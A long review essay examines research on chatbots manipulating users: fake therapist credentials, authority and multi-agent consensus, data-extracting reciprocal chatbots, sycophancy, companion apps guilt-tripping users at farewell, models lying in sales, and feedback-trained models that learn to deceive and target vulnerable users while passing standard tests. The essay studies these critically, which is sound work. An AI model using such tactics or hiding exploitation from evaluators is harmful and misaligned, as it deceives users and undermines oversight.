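
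Meta changed its safeguards so that a user who asks for a licensed therapist gets a script saying the bot is not licensed. 404 Media found that bots with no connection to therapy gave the same script when someone used the words "licensed therapist", so the phrase seems to trigger the script regardless of context. A bot could presumably still sound like a clinician without using the phrase.

The case shows that the bots would invent qualifications, but not that these claims influenced users. Nobody randomly assigned users to a therapist bot with or without a licence number and measured what they disclosed or which advice they followed. Although a licence number is an odd credential for software, the reporter could have been misled without mistaking the bot for a human, because a user could reasonably suppose that a company had put an AI system through some kind of approval.

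### Obeying a machine

Following advice is different from obeying an order. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as willingness to meet the demands of a legitimate authority, even against one's own values. In Stanley Milgram's classic experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions with 740 people and found that 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum shock. The experimenter's legitimacy was one of eight factors that influenced whether they did.

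Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, replaced the experimenter with a robot in a milder version of Milgram's experiment that stops at 150 volts (Science in Poland). Obedience was very high with both the robot and a professor. Each group had only 20 people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Those who obeyed the robot may have been obeying the university that put it there.

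A later experiment by some of the same researchers did find a difference. Participants did the tedious job of changing the extensions of computer files, and a robot or a human urged them on when they paused. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent the human. People changed 224 files on average for the robot and 355 for the human. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews other research on robots. In some of it, people complied more with a robot that had authority, and in some they complied more with one that had none.

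In the largest of these tests, reported in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans 20 coins, worth ten cents each, that disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins. The instructions included a rule to wait until a sign changed, which took 12 seconds and so cost participants $1.20. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty. When the instructions attributed the rule to ChatGPT, 64.3 per cent of participants followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent when they attributed it to another participant.

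People obeyed a rule attributed to ChatGPT as often as one attributed to an anonymous stranger on a survey site. This is good evidence that attributing a rule to a machine does not make people less likely to obey it, but poor evidence that ChatGPT has authority of its own, because such a stranger has hardly any. Participants in both groups also received the rule through the researchers' instructions.

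Jones and colleagues found that people followed a language model's advice 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent. But the human advisers were fellow participants, not experts. In another of their experiments, simply stating the AI's answer persuaded people much less than a conversation did, so the AI's authority alone cannot explain its success.

### Social proof

Social proof is the tendency to treat what other people think or do as a guide to what is correct. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people go along with a group because they assume the others are probably right, from normative conformity, in which they go along to fit in or avoid the consequences of standing out. Solomon Asch showed how strong the combination can be by asking people to make an easy visual judgement after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. *More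 Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) recounts that his participants went along with the group on 37 per cent of the trials on average.

Agreement is good evidence when the people who agree have judged independently. Suppose three independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and all three are wrong 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³), so when they agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. If the three are copies of one model under different names, they always agree and are still right only 70 per cent of the time. A company can create such copies in minutes, and the user sees three names whether or not the advisers are independent.

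Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, came closest to testing the effect of the number of voices alone. They told 93 people that they would discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same in every group, whether one agent made them all or several took turns. When the agents disagreed with the participants, people who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one moved 0.16 points away.

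Participants knew they were talking to AI. They did not report finding the arguments more informative when several agents made them, which is reasonable because the arguments were identical. But they felt more pressure to agree with three agents (3.85 out of 7) than with one (2.94). One participant felt like an outsider for "a split second" on reading that the agents Bella, Cody and Nathan all agreed.

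Five agents did not move opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that so much opposition makes people defend their freedom to disagree. With only about 30 people in each group, though, the difference between three and five agents could be due to chance, and the effect of three agents appeared on only one of the two topics.

Tsuchiya and Baba asked 348 people in Japan to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants then saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, and could change their own. Having more advisers did not consistently make people rely on them more. The results for panels of three show that agreement among the advisers mattered much more.

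| Task | Switched to the panel's answer, unanimous panel | Switched, one adviser dissenting | Kept a correct answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept it, one adviser dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

If unanimous panels are usually right, it was reasonable for the people in the last two columns to defer to them, even when that meant giving up a correct answer. Panels of three made people more accurate than a single adviser did on two of the three tasks. The researchers also did not assign unanimity at random. It arose on particular cases, which may have differed in other ways. The danger is that someone could stage a unanimous panel that is not accurate.

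In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) controlled which agents agreed with the participant. The 127 participants, each in a group chat with three agents, changed their opinions fastest when all three opposed them, and changed them more on factual claims than on questions of value. One opponent and two supporters had the least effect. But three opponents also make more opposing arguments than one, and nobody chatted with a single agent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of the amount of argument. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants inferred coordinated pressure and held on to their original view more firmly.

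Before language models, researchers tested whether people conform to robots. Adults' resistance seems to depend on the task. A 2018 study by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) compares this with work by Nicole Salomons and colleagues, who found that adults conform too in a different version of Asch's experiment. Tsuchiya and Baba note that people conform less to robots than to humans in simple visual tasks, but conform more readily when the answer is uncertain, as it is for most things people ask a chatbot.

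In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt an expression when they thought it came from an AI, but pressure to conform pushed them towards expressions close to the group's norm. The agents' influence depended on whether they agreed with one another at the start and stuck to their position. Developers can easily program agents to do both.

### A direct comparison of the tactics

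A chatbot can also claim majority support without showing evidence of it, for example by telling a customer that most people choose the yearly plan. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) compared messages that suggested majority support with messages that invoked experts, urgency or the common good. Each of the 120 participants completed twelve tasks. On the paper's "behavioral vulnerability index", which runs from 0 to 1, authority scored highest, at 0.58, followed by emotional urgency at 0.53, social proof at 0.49 and appeals to the common good at 0.46. Neutral replies scored 0.22.

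This ranking is weak evidence that authority is the strongest tactic. The index for each person is

α₁*C* + α₂(1 − *T*) + α₃*E*

where *C* is compliance, *T* is "trust calibration", *E* is emotional reactivity and the α's are weights. Asif and colleagues report neither the weights nor separate compliance rates, so readers cannot tell how often each tactic changed a decision. They measure *T* as the change in people's stated trust in AI. Taken literally, a message that made people trust the AI more would lower their vulnerability score. *E* comes from software that rates the emotion in participants' written comments, which means that a frightening message could score highly just by frightening people.

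The participants came from academic mailing lists and online professional communities, and a third had a background in computer science. The gap between authority and urgency is only 0.05, and the paper does not test whether it could be due to chance. The statistics also conflict. The main test implies that the type of message explains about 19 per cent of the relevant variation, but the paper gives 41 per cent. It also reports the correlation between a message's intensity and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

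Asif and colleagues also report that the effects of authority last longest and spread most between people. These results depend heavily on models, one of them adapted from epidemic modeling. Even the neutral replies had a "persistence" score of 0.32 after a week, although they contained no manipulation that could persist. An algorithm also wrote the messages to be as manipulative as possible within each category, and it may have been better at imitating experts than at making up claims about what many people think or do.

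## Reciprocity, commitment, flattery and guilt

Tactics based on reciprocity, commitment, flattery and guilt need some history between the two parties, such as a favour, a small agreement, a compliment or enough friendly talk to make leaving feel rude. A chatbot can create that history in minutes, at almost no cost. A doctor's title or a unanimous panel can sway someone sooner, within the first minute of a conversation.

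Responding to these tactics is less clearly a mistake than following a number from a wheel of fortune. Thanking a machine takes a second and keeps up a habit that serves people well elsewhere. The habit becomes a bias in the strict sense when people give up something they would rather have kept, such as money, private information or an evening, for a reason that does not apply to a machine.

### Returning a computer's favours

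Reciprocity is the tendency to give back what one has received. It applies to confidences as well as favours, since people who hear something personal tend to share something personal in return.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer, did better work and felt happier. The task was to put coloured squares in order of brightness, supposedly to help the computer reach a goal of its own. The comparison with a different computer is a good test of reciprocity, because if a useful machine had merely put people in a good mood, they would have helped any computer that asked. Fogg and Nass also found signs that people retaliate against a computer that has served them badly.

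Moon (2000) similarly found that people gave more intimate answers to a computer that had first "disclosed" something about itself. The computer had nothing personal to reveal, so the form of an exchange was apparently enough to make people reciprocate.

Nobody could have mistaken a desktop computer of that period for a person. The participants also lost little by being kind to it, since they had come to the laboratory to do tasks anyway. Reeves and Nass (1996) describe a related courtesy, in which people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did. People lose nothing by softening an answer for a machine's sake, but the softened answer can mislead others, because a company whose chatbot asks users to review it will presumably get inflated reviews.

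### Chatbots built to collect personal data

Confiding in a chatbot is riskier when its operator wants the information for its own purposes. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three openly available language models with four system prompts. Participants could pick any topic. They knew that they were talking to a chatbot, but not that nine of the twelve had instructions to extract personal information. The researchers told them afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

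The benign chatbots had an ordinary prompt. The direct ones had instructions to ask openly for personal information in every exchange. The user-benefit ones had to deal with the user's request first and then ask. The reciprocal chatbots also had to respond with sympathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences, accept the user's feelings without judgment and promise confidentiality. Software then counted the personal details in each transcript, using 103 categories.

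The researchers also compared what people told the chatbots with the recruitment site's records on them. They confirmed 40 cases of false details among participants who admitted giving them.

| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | How users saw it | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to none | Low risk, trusted | 3 |
| Direct | Most (level with user-benefit) | Higher risk, less trusted | 16 |
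| User-benefit | Most (level with direct) | Higher risk, less trusted | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than those two, many more than benign | Lower risk than those two, trusted about as much as benign | 4 |

The paper's abstract calls the social strategy the most effective, but the reciprocal chatbots collected significantly less information than the direct and user-benefit ones. However, people rarely lied to the reciprocal chatbots. Some users of the other chatbots gave invented names, and one said the name was fictitious "for safety reasons". The software counted invented details as well as real ones, so the gap in true information must be smaller than the gap in the totals.

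All three kinds of malicious chatbot asked for personal data about equally often, but users found the reciprocal chatbots' questions as relevant and justified as those of the benign chatbots. Participants expressed discomfort in 33.6 per cent of conversations with the direct chatbots, 19 per cent of those with the user-benefit ones and none of those with the reciprocal ones. When someone wanted advice on changing jobs, for example, a user-benefit chatbot asked for their name and age. That person had expected questions about their skills, and had to repeat the request. The reciprocal chatbots' questions tended to follow from what the user had just said.

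This makes it doubtful that reciprocity itself produced the effect. The reciprocal prompt combined several techniques, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The stories about other people were the closest thing to an exchange of confidences, but a few participants disliked them, calling them "inauthentic" or "unnecessary". Nobody complained about the supportive tone. The better-timed questions may have mattered more than any sense of owing the chatbot something. In a real attack, the promise of confidentiality would also be a lie, so a user who believed it would be deceived whether or not they felt any urge to reciprocate.

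Most of what people revealed was fairly harmless. They mentioned their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health and income less often. Telling a chatbot your age when it is giving you career advice is sensible if it uses your age for the advice. If the participants made a mistake, it was about the purpose of the questions, which they could not check. They may also have trusted the chatbot because a university was running the study.

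Still, people seem to disclose details in conversation that they would withhold elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues gave a separate group of 50 people a form that promised a more personal chat in return for voluntary details, and only 24 per cent filled in anything. When the chatbots ran on the largest model, 97.5 per cent of people disclosed something to the user-benefit version and 93 per cent to the reciprocal one. The form had a skip button, which a conversation lacks, and leaving a question unanswered may feel like ignoring someone. Politeness may therefore explain some of the disclosures, which people made even to chatbots they distrusted.

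### From a small yes to a larger one

Commitment and consistency are Cialdini's terms for people's tendency to act in line with what they have already said or done. This tendency often makes people reliable, but it misleads them when a small step taken without much thought settles a larger question they have not considered on its merits.

Salespeople exploit commitment with the foot-in-the-door technique, getting agreement to a small request before making a bigger one. Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, trace the technique to an experiment that Freedman and Fraser published in 1966. Psychologists phoned housewives and asked a few questions about the household products they used. Three days later they called again and asked whether researchers could come and spend two hours going through the cupboards. These women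 were twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request. One explanation is that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior. Someone who has answered a few questions may conclude that they are the sort of person who helps with surveys.

A chatbot can easily work in the same order, because a conversation already consists of small steps. Adam and colleagues had 153 Germans ask a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked them to fill in a questionnaire that took five to seven minutes. In some groups, it asked for a rating of one to five stars before making this request. The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. The more human version introduced itself as Alex, called itself "I", asked how the user was and reacted to the reply. The table gives the share of people who agreed to the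 questionnaire.

| | Plain chatbot | Human-like chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire request only | 63% | 84% |
| Star rating first | 77% | 95% |

With the plain chatbot, the foot-in-the-door technique raised agreement from 63 to 77 per cent, so people were about 1.2 times as likely to say yes. The paper's conclusion that people were "more than twice as likely" to agree treats its odds ratio of 2.5 as a ratio of probabilities, which is an easy way to misread an odds ratio.

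Even that may be too high, because the researchers followed earlier studies of the technique and dropped 22 people who had refused to give a star rating. People who will not click on a star are probably less willing than most to fill in a questionnaire, and the groups that never got the small request still contained people like them. If the groups were of similar size and none of the 22 would have agreed to the questionnaire, counting them would lower agreement in the two star-rating groups together from about 86 per cent to about 65, below the roughly 74 per cent in the other two. Some of the 22 might well have agreed, but the exclusion alone could account for the whole effect.

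The human-like touches do not have this problem, and they made a bigger difference. Social presence, the feeling of human contact, statistically mediated their effect. The participants knew throughout that they were dealing with a chatbot, and the human-like version asked them whether they had used one before. Adam and colleagues therefore advise companies to say openly that the chatbot is a machine, since pretending otherwise may not benefit them.

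Agreeing to give a few minutes to a chatbot that has just answered your question looks more like courtesy than error. Agreeing also took little effort, because the conversation ended once people clicked yes or no, and nobody checked whether they would have finished the questionnaire. This experiment is poor evidence that a bank could sell a loan by making requests in the same order. Adam and colleagues expected the technique to work because little was at stake, and they cite earlier findings that people are most consistent when they care little about the request.

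### Flattery

Flattery relies on liking, which is also on Cialdini's list. It is praise that a speaker chooses for its effect, whether or not the other person deserves it.

In *Silicon sycophants*, also from 1997, Fogg and Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback. Those given insincere praise reacted more positively than those given generic feedback. Enjoying a compliment from a machine is a mistake only when the compliment changes a judgement that matters.

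Language models often flatter people by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or praise sycophancy, and it can arise without anyone instructing the model, partly because users reward it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models that are now dated, including GPT-4o. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in a set of statements about harmful behaviour, including forging a supervisor's signature.

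Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum, and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much people who received sycophantic replies differed from the rest, on scales from 1 to 7.

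| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, source label varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still present, where people knew the facts and had a real relationship to consider. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had not.

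These figures compare approval with disapproval, so they do not show how far approval alone shifts people. The critical replies must account for part of the difference, as they presumably made some people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. When they tried out neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

In the second experiment, the researchers labelled the same replies as coming from an AI or from another person. People trusted the replies less and thought they were worse when they were labelled as AI, but the replies influenced their view of the quarrel just as much. The first experiment compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one, and the style made no significant difference to people's judgements. If people had agreed because they liked the chatbot, the warm style should have had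 a larger effect, so liking seems an unlikely explanation.

A better explanation is that people treated the chatbot's approval as evidence. The effect was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". It is reasonable to consider an outsider's view, but the more readily the outsider approves of people who are wrong, the less that approval should count.

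Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that they were right or wrong in a quarrel. Their adviser backs people 90 per cent of the time when they are right and 10 per cent of the time when they are wrong. If the adviser backs them, the chance that they were right rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent. If the adviser instead backs people 51 per cent of the time when they are wrong, as the models did with the Reddit posts, approval raises the chance only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.51), or about 64 per cent. The 90 per cent approval rate is invented, but the comparison shows how users are likely to go wrong, by trusting a sycophantic adviser's approval as much as a stricter one's. A user who sees only their own conversations has little chance of noticing this mistake, because they never see the chatbot agree with the other side.

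People can be civil about a compliment without believing it, so politeness doesn't explain why a chatbot's flattery works on them, and the flattery may lose them a friend. Users also have little reason to look elsewhere. In the live chats, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back. A company that simply follows its ratings would therefore keep the sycophancy, even if it never decided to flatter users.

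### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and they do better commercially when users stay longer, so a goodbye is an obvious moment to intervene. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that nearly a quarter of the users of three such apps say goodbye before they leave. The researchers then ran 200 brief chats on each of six apps, with simulated users who ended by saying goodbye, and sorted the apps' replies.

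On PolyBuzz, 59 per cent of replies to farewells used some form of emotional manipulation, compared with 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, produced no such replies, so the practice is a choice or an oversight rather than a necessity for companion apps. The paper's average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31 per cent. Although the abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", only the apps' replies were real.

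The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some replies appealed to guilt by implying that the user's absence would hurt the chatbot. Others used fear of missing out, hinting at a secret or a treat for those who stayed.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", an AI companion running on GPT-4. A pop-up then notified them that the required time was over, and they had to send one of three prewritten goodbyes. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

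| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average number of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Mentions one more thing to say before they go | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

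All five messages kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's headline claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14x" can only refer to the number of messages, because time rose about sixfold at most, which meant less than a minute and a half.

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt on reading the reply, and tested which feelings could statistically account for the extra chatting. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five replies but not for the extra time, which suggests that people stayed just long enough to object. Enjoyment accounted for none of the effect, and guilt didn't either, even when Jessie claimed to need the user. The researchers had expected the result for guilt, because guilt usually requires a closer relationship than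 people can form in fifteen minutes. These analyses are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because they rely on what people remembered feeling, and those feelings were not randomly assigned.

A further experiment with 1,160 people supports the part about curiosity. It compared only the plain goodbye and the "one more thing" message, after a chat of five or fifteen minutes. The message raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. It kept people just as long after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so the tactic does not seem to depend on a relationship.

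Much of this looks like good manners. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative message, and classed 42.8 per cent of the replies as polite. Three quarters of these people said again that they were leaving. One participant, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Some of the difference also arises simply because announcing one more thing to say invites a reply, whereas a plain goodbye needs none.

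Participants knew that Jessie was an AI, and they lost very little by staying another minute. The experimenters had told them to say goodbye, so they had not decided to leave themselves. A real user who needs to sleep may get a message like this every night, and it works against that goal. Replying as the participants did could be a mistake for that user, though nobody has measured how often such messages lead to one.

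People can often tell when a chatbot is manipulating them, but this does not always put them off. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people a short exchange that ended with one of the replies. Readers found all five messages more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The begging and grabbing messages also made them much more inclined to give up the app, scoring 70 and 74 out of 100 against 46 for the neutral farewell. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people longest, scored 43, no worse than the neutral one.

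Recognising a tactic may still help a little. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Julian De Freitas, says that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. If so, persuasion knowledge offers some protection here, where a user can close the app. It is less useful against an anchor, whose effect people cannot feel.

Experiments with strangers may understate the effect of guilt. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into carrying on, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show how common such messages are or how much longer they make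 people stay. These users had knowingly chosen an AI partner, so they would have learned nothing new from a label. But if the companion cannot be hurt, staying to spare its feelings is a mistake, and someone could lose months to it rather than the minute or so that Jessie gained.

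## How chatbots come to use these tactics

When a chatbot guilt-trips a user or invents a licence number, the user cannot tell why. The operator may have asked for the tactic, or may have given the model only a goal, such as keeping subscribers. Or training may have made the tactic more likely, because replies that used it led to approval, longer visits or more sales.

Where a tactic comes from affects who is to blame for it and what would stop it. An operator who tells a chatbot to create false urgency intends the tactic. An operator who asks only for sales may not intend it, but has taken a risk they could have reduced. If the tactic comes from training, nobody may have chosen it, and editing the system prompt may not remove it.

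### From a goal to a tactic

An operator can get a chatbot to use a tactic by describing it in the system prompt, which takes no technical skill. Zhan and colleagues did this to make their reciprocal chatbots offer sympathy, anecdotes and promises of confidentiality. Such a prompt is also good evidence of what the operator intended, though people outside the company may never see it.

Giving a chatbot a goal can be enough to make it use these tactics, because language models learn from human writing, which includes sales scripts, fundraising letters and lovers' quarrels. A model can guilt-trip a user even if nobody has told it how.

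In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings to find out how much the operator's wording matters. They changed the system prompt in five steps, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, with one version that did not mention it. They also varied the reward for success and how much manipulation would help. In the sales setting, the model had a list of a product's true features and known defects, and a scripted buyer asked it five factual questions. The score was the share of answers that were false or misleading.

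By the researchers' measure, product quality affected this score more than three times as strongly as the wording of the prompt. Honest answers about a defective product lose the sale, so an operator can make a model lie more by giving it a bad product to sell, even without mentioning lying. But all six models complied when the prompt forbade manipulation, so an operator could have reduced the risk by adding a sentence or two to the prompt.

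In other settings the operator's choices mattered more. When the models played a game in which everyone pays into a common pool, the wording of the prompt had the largest effect on how much they exploited the others. In a bargaining game, the penalty for lying had the largest effect. An email-sorting task included a hidden warning that messages on a certain topic would count against the model's performance. When given permission to manipulate, four of the six models misfiled those messages more often than other mail, by over 25 percentage points, while Claude hardly ever misfiled them.

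A model's behaviour in one setting did little to predict its behaviour in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in five of the settings and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales. Rankings of only six models are imprecise, but the result is a reason not to rely on a chatbot's performance in some other test when deciding whether to trust it with customers.

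No human took part in the experiment, and the scripted buyer asked the same questions whatever the model replied. A false answer about a defect is also plain deception, which doesn't depend on a bias such as anchoring. So while the experiment shows when models mislead, it cannot show that a model with a sales target will find the weak points in a person's judgement.

### Training a machine to find weaknesses

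Training can uncover weak points in human decision-making that nobody has named. The clearest demonstration with human participants, which involved no conversation, comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. After each choice, they saw a smiley face if they had earned a cent and a sad face if they had not.

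Dezfouli and colleagues built a computer program, in three steps, to make people pick one of two squares, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, the program set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole session, so neither was the better choice overall.

1. They took the recorded choices of 484 people who had done the task without any such interference, and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
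2. They froze that network and used it as a stand-in for a person. A second network, the adversary, practised against it, placing the rewards and earning a point whenever the stand-in chose the target. This allowed far more practice than human volunteers could have provided.
3. They set the trained adversary against 157 new people online. The first network followed each person's choices and passed the adversary a running summary, so that it could adapt to that person.

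People chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 50 per cent for two equally rewarded squares. The stand-in had been somewhat easier to steer, choosing the target 76.4 per cent of the time.

In simulated runs, the adversary put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to look there. For people who tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it. No programmer wrote these rules, and they depended on human habits. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm got the model of human choices to pick the target only 58.1 per cent of the time.

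These people may not have been biased. Someone who has seen one square give rewards often and the other rarely has good reason to prefer the first. If they made a mistake, it was treating what they had seen as a fair sample, and cherry-picking relies on the same mistake. Dezfouli and colleagues leave it to later research to connect the habits their adversary exploited with known cognitive biases.

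The experimenters also used a task that looks more like a relationship. In each of ten rounds, people received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained only to maximise its earnings learned a confidence trick, repaying generously at first, then cutting its repayments sharply and returning nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them, so the same method can serve a decent goal.

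The third task gave a much weaker result. People had to press a key at a common signal and hold back at a rare one, and the adversary could only choose when the rare signals came. People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

A chatbot chooses among sentences, which vary far more than rewards on two squares, so people's responses are much harder to predict. Still, a company with millions of logged conversations has data it could use for the first step.

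### Rewarding approval and sales

Companies can also train a chatbot directly on how people react to it, without building a model of the user. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies supply the data for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training. They let it talk to simulated users, collected the users' ratings, trained it to produce more replies like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones, and repeated the cycle.

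In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or use violence, and they rewarded the model for giving it, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training. The model also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the drawbacks when someone was considering something harmful.

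Most people presumably do not reward a therapist for telling them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which as few as 2 per cent of users did. The model received background notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when the notes did not mention gullibility.

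Training on users' ratings rewards a model for telling users apart and giving each group what it approves of. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve of good advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-up, while a model that identifies those two users and encourages them instead gets 100. The gain is small, but the ratings include no penalty to offset it.

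Such targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that exploited 2 per cent of its users scored the same as it had before training. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, it led the model to replace lies about the booking with subtler attempts to talk users out of the trip, such as asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

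The model's written reasoning was not much help either. It nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user, so someone checking it for a plan to exploit people would usually not have found one. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply.

All the users in these experiments were language models whose preferences the researchers had written. The results therefore show that training will produce models that exploit any users who reward harmful replies, but not how many such users exist. The evidence is better for flattery, a milder case, because people in Cheng and colleagues' live chats gave the sycophantic model higher ratings. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' feedback produced models that misled those evaluators about whether answers were correct.

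Models can also be rewarded for making sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write competing election messages, social media posts and sales pitches for electronics. Twenty simulated readers chose between each pair, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. Human participants then compared product descriptions that one of the models wrote before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent).

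GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other problems. These became more common after training in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which make the changes sound larger than they were. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of sales pitches. The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the gain came from a different training method. The biggest change was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, while it fell in the other model's posts.

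In both studies, the researchers rewarded models for approval or sales and got some deception as well, which is careless influence in Klenk's sense. Until a company discovered such deception, it could honestly say it had not intended it. If it then kept the same reward, it would be choosing the deception as well as the revenue.

### How often models use the tactics in tests

Tests of how often chatbots manipulate people mostly measure how easily testers can get the chatbots to do it. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and looked for six "dark patterns", a term for designs that steer people against their own interests. On average, they found the pattern they were testing for in 48 per cent of replies, with rates ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All of these models are now well out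 of date.

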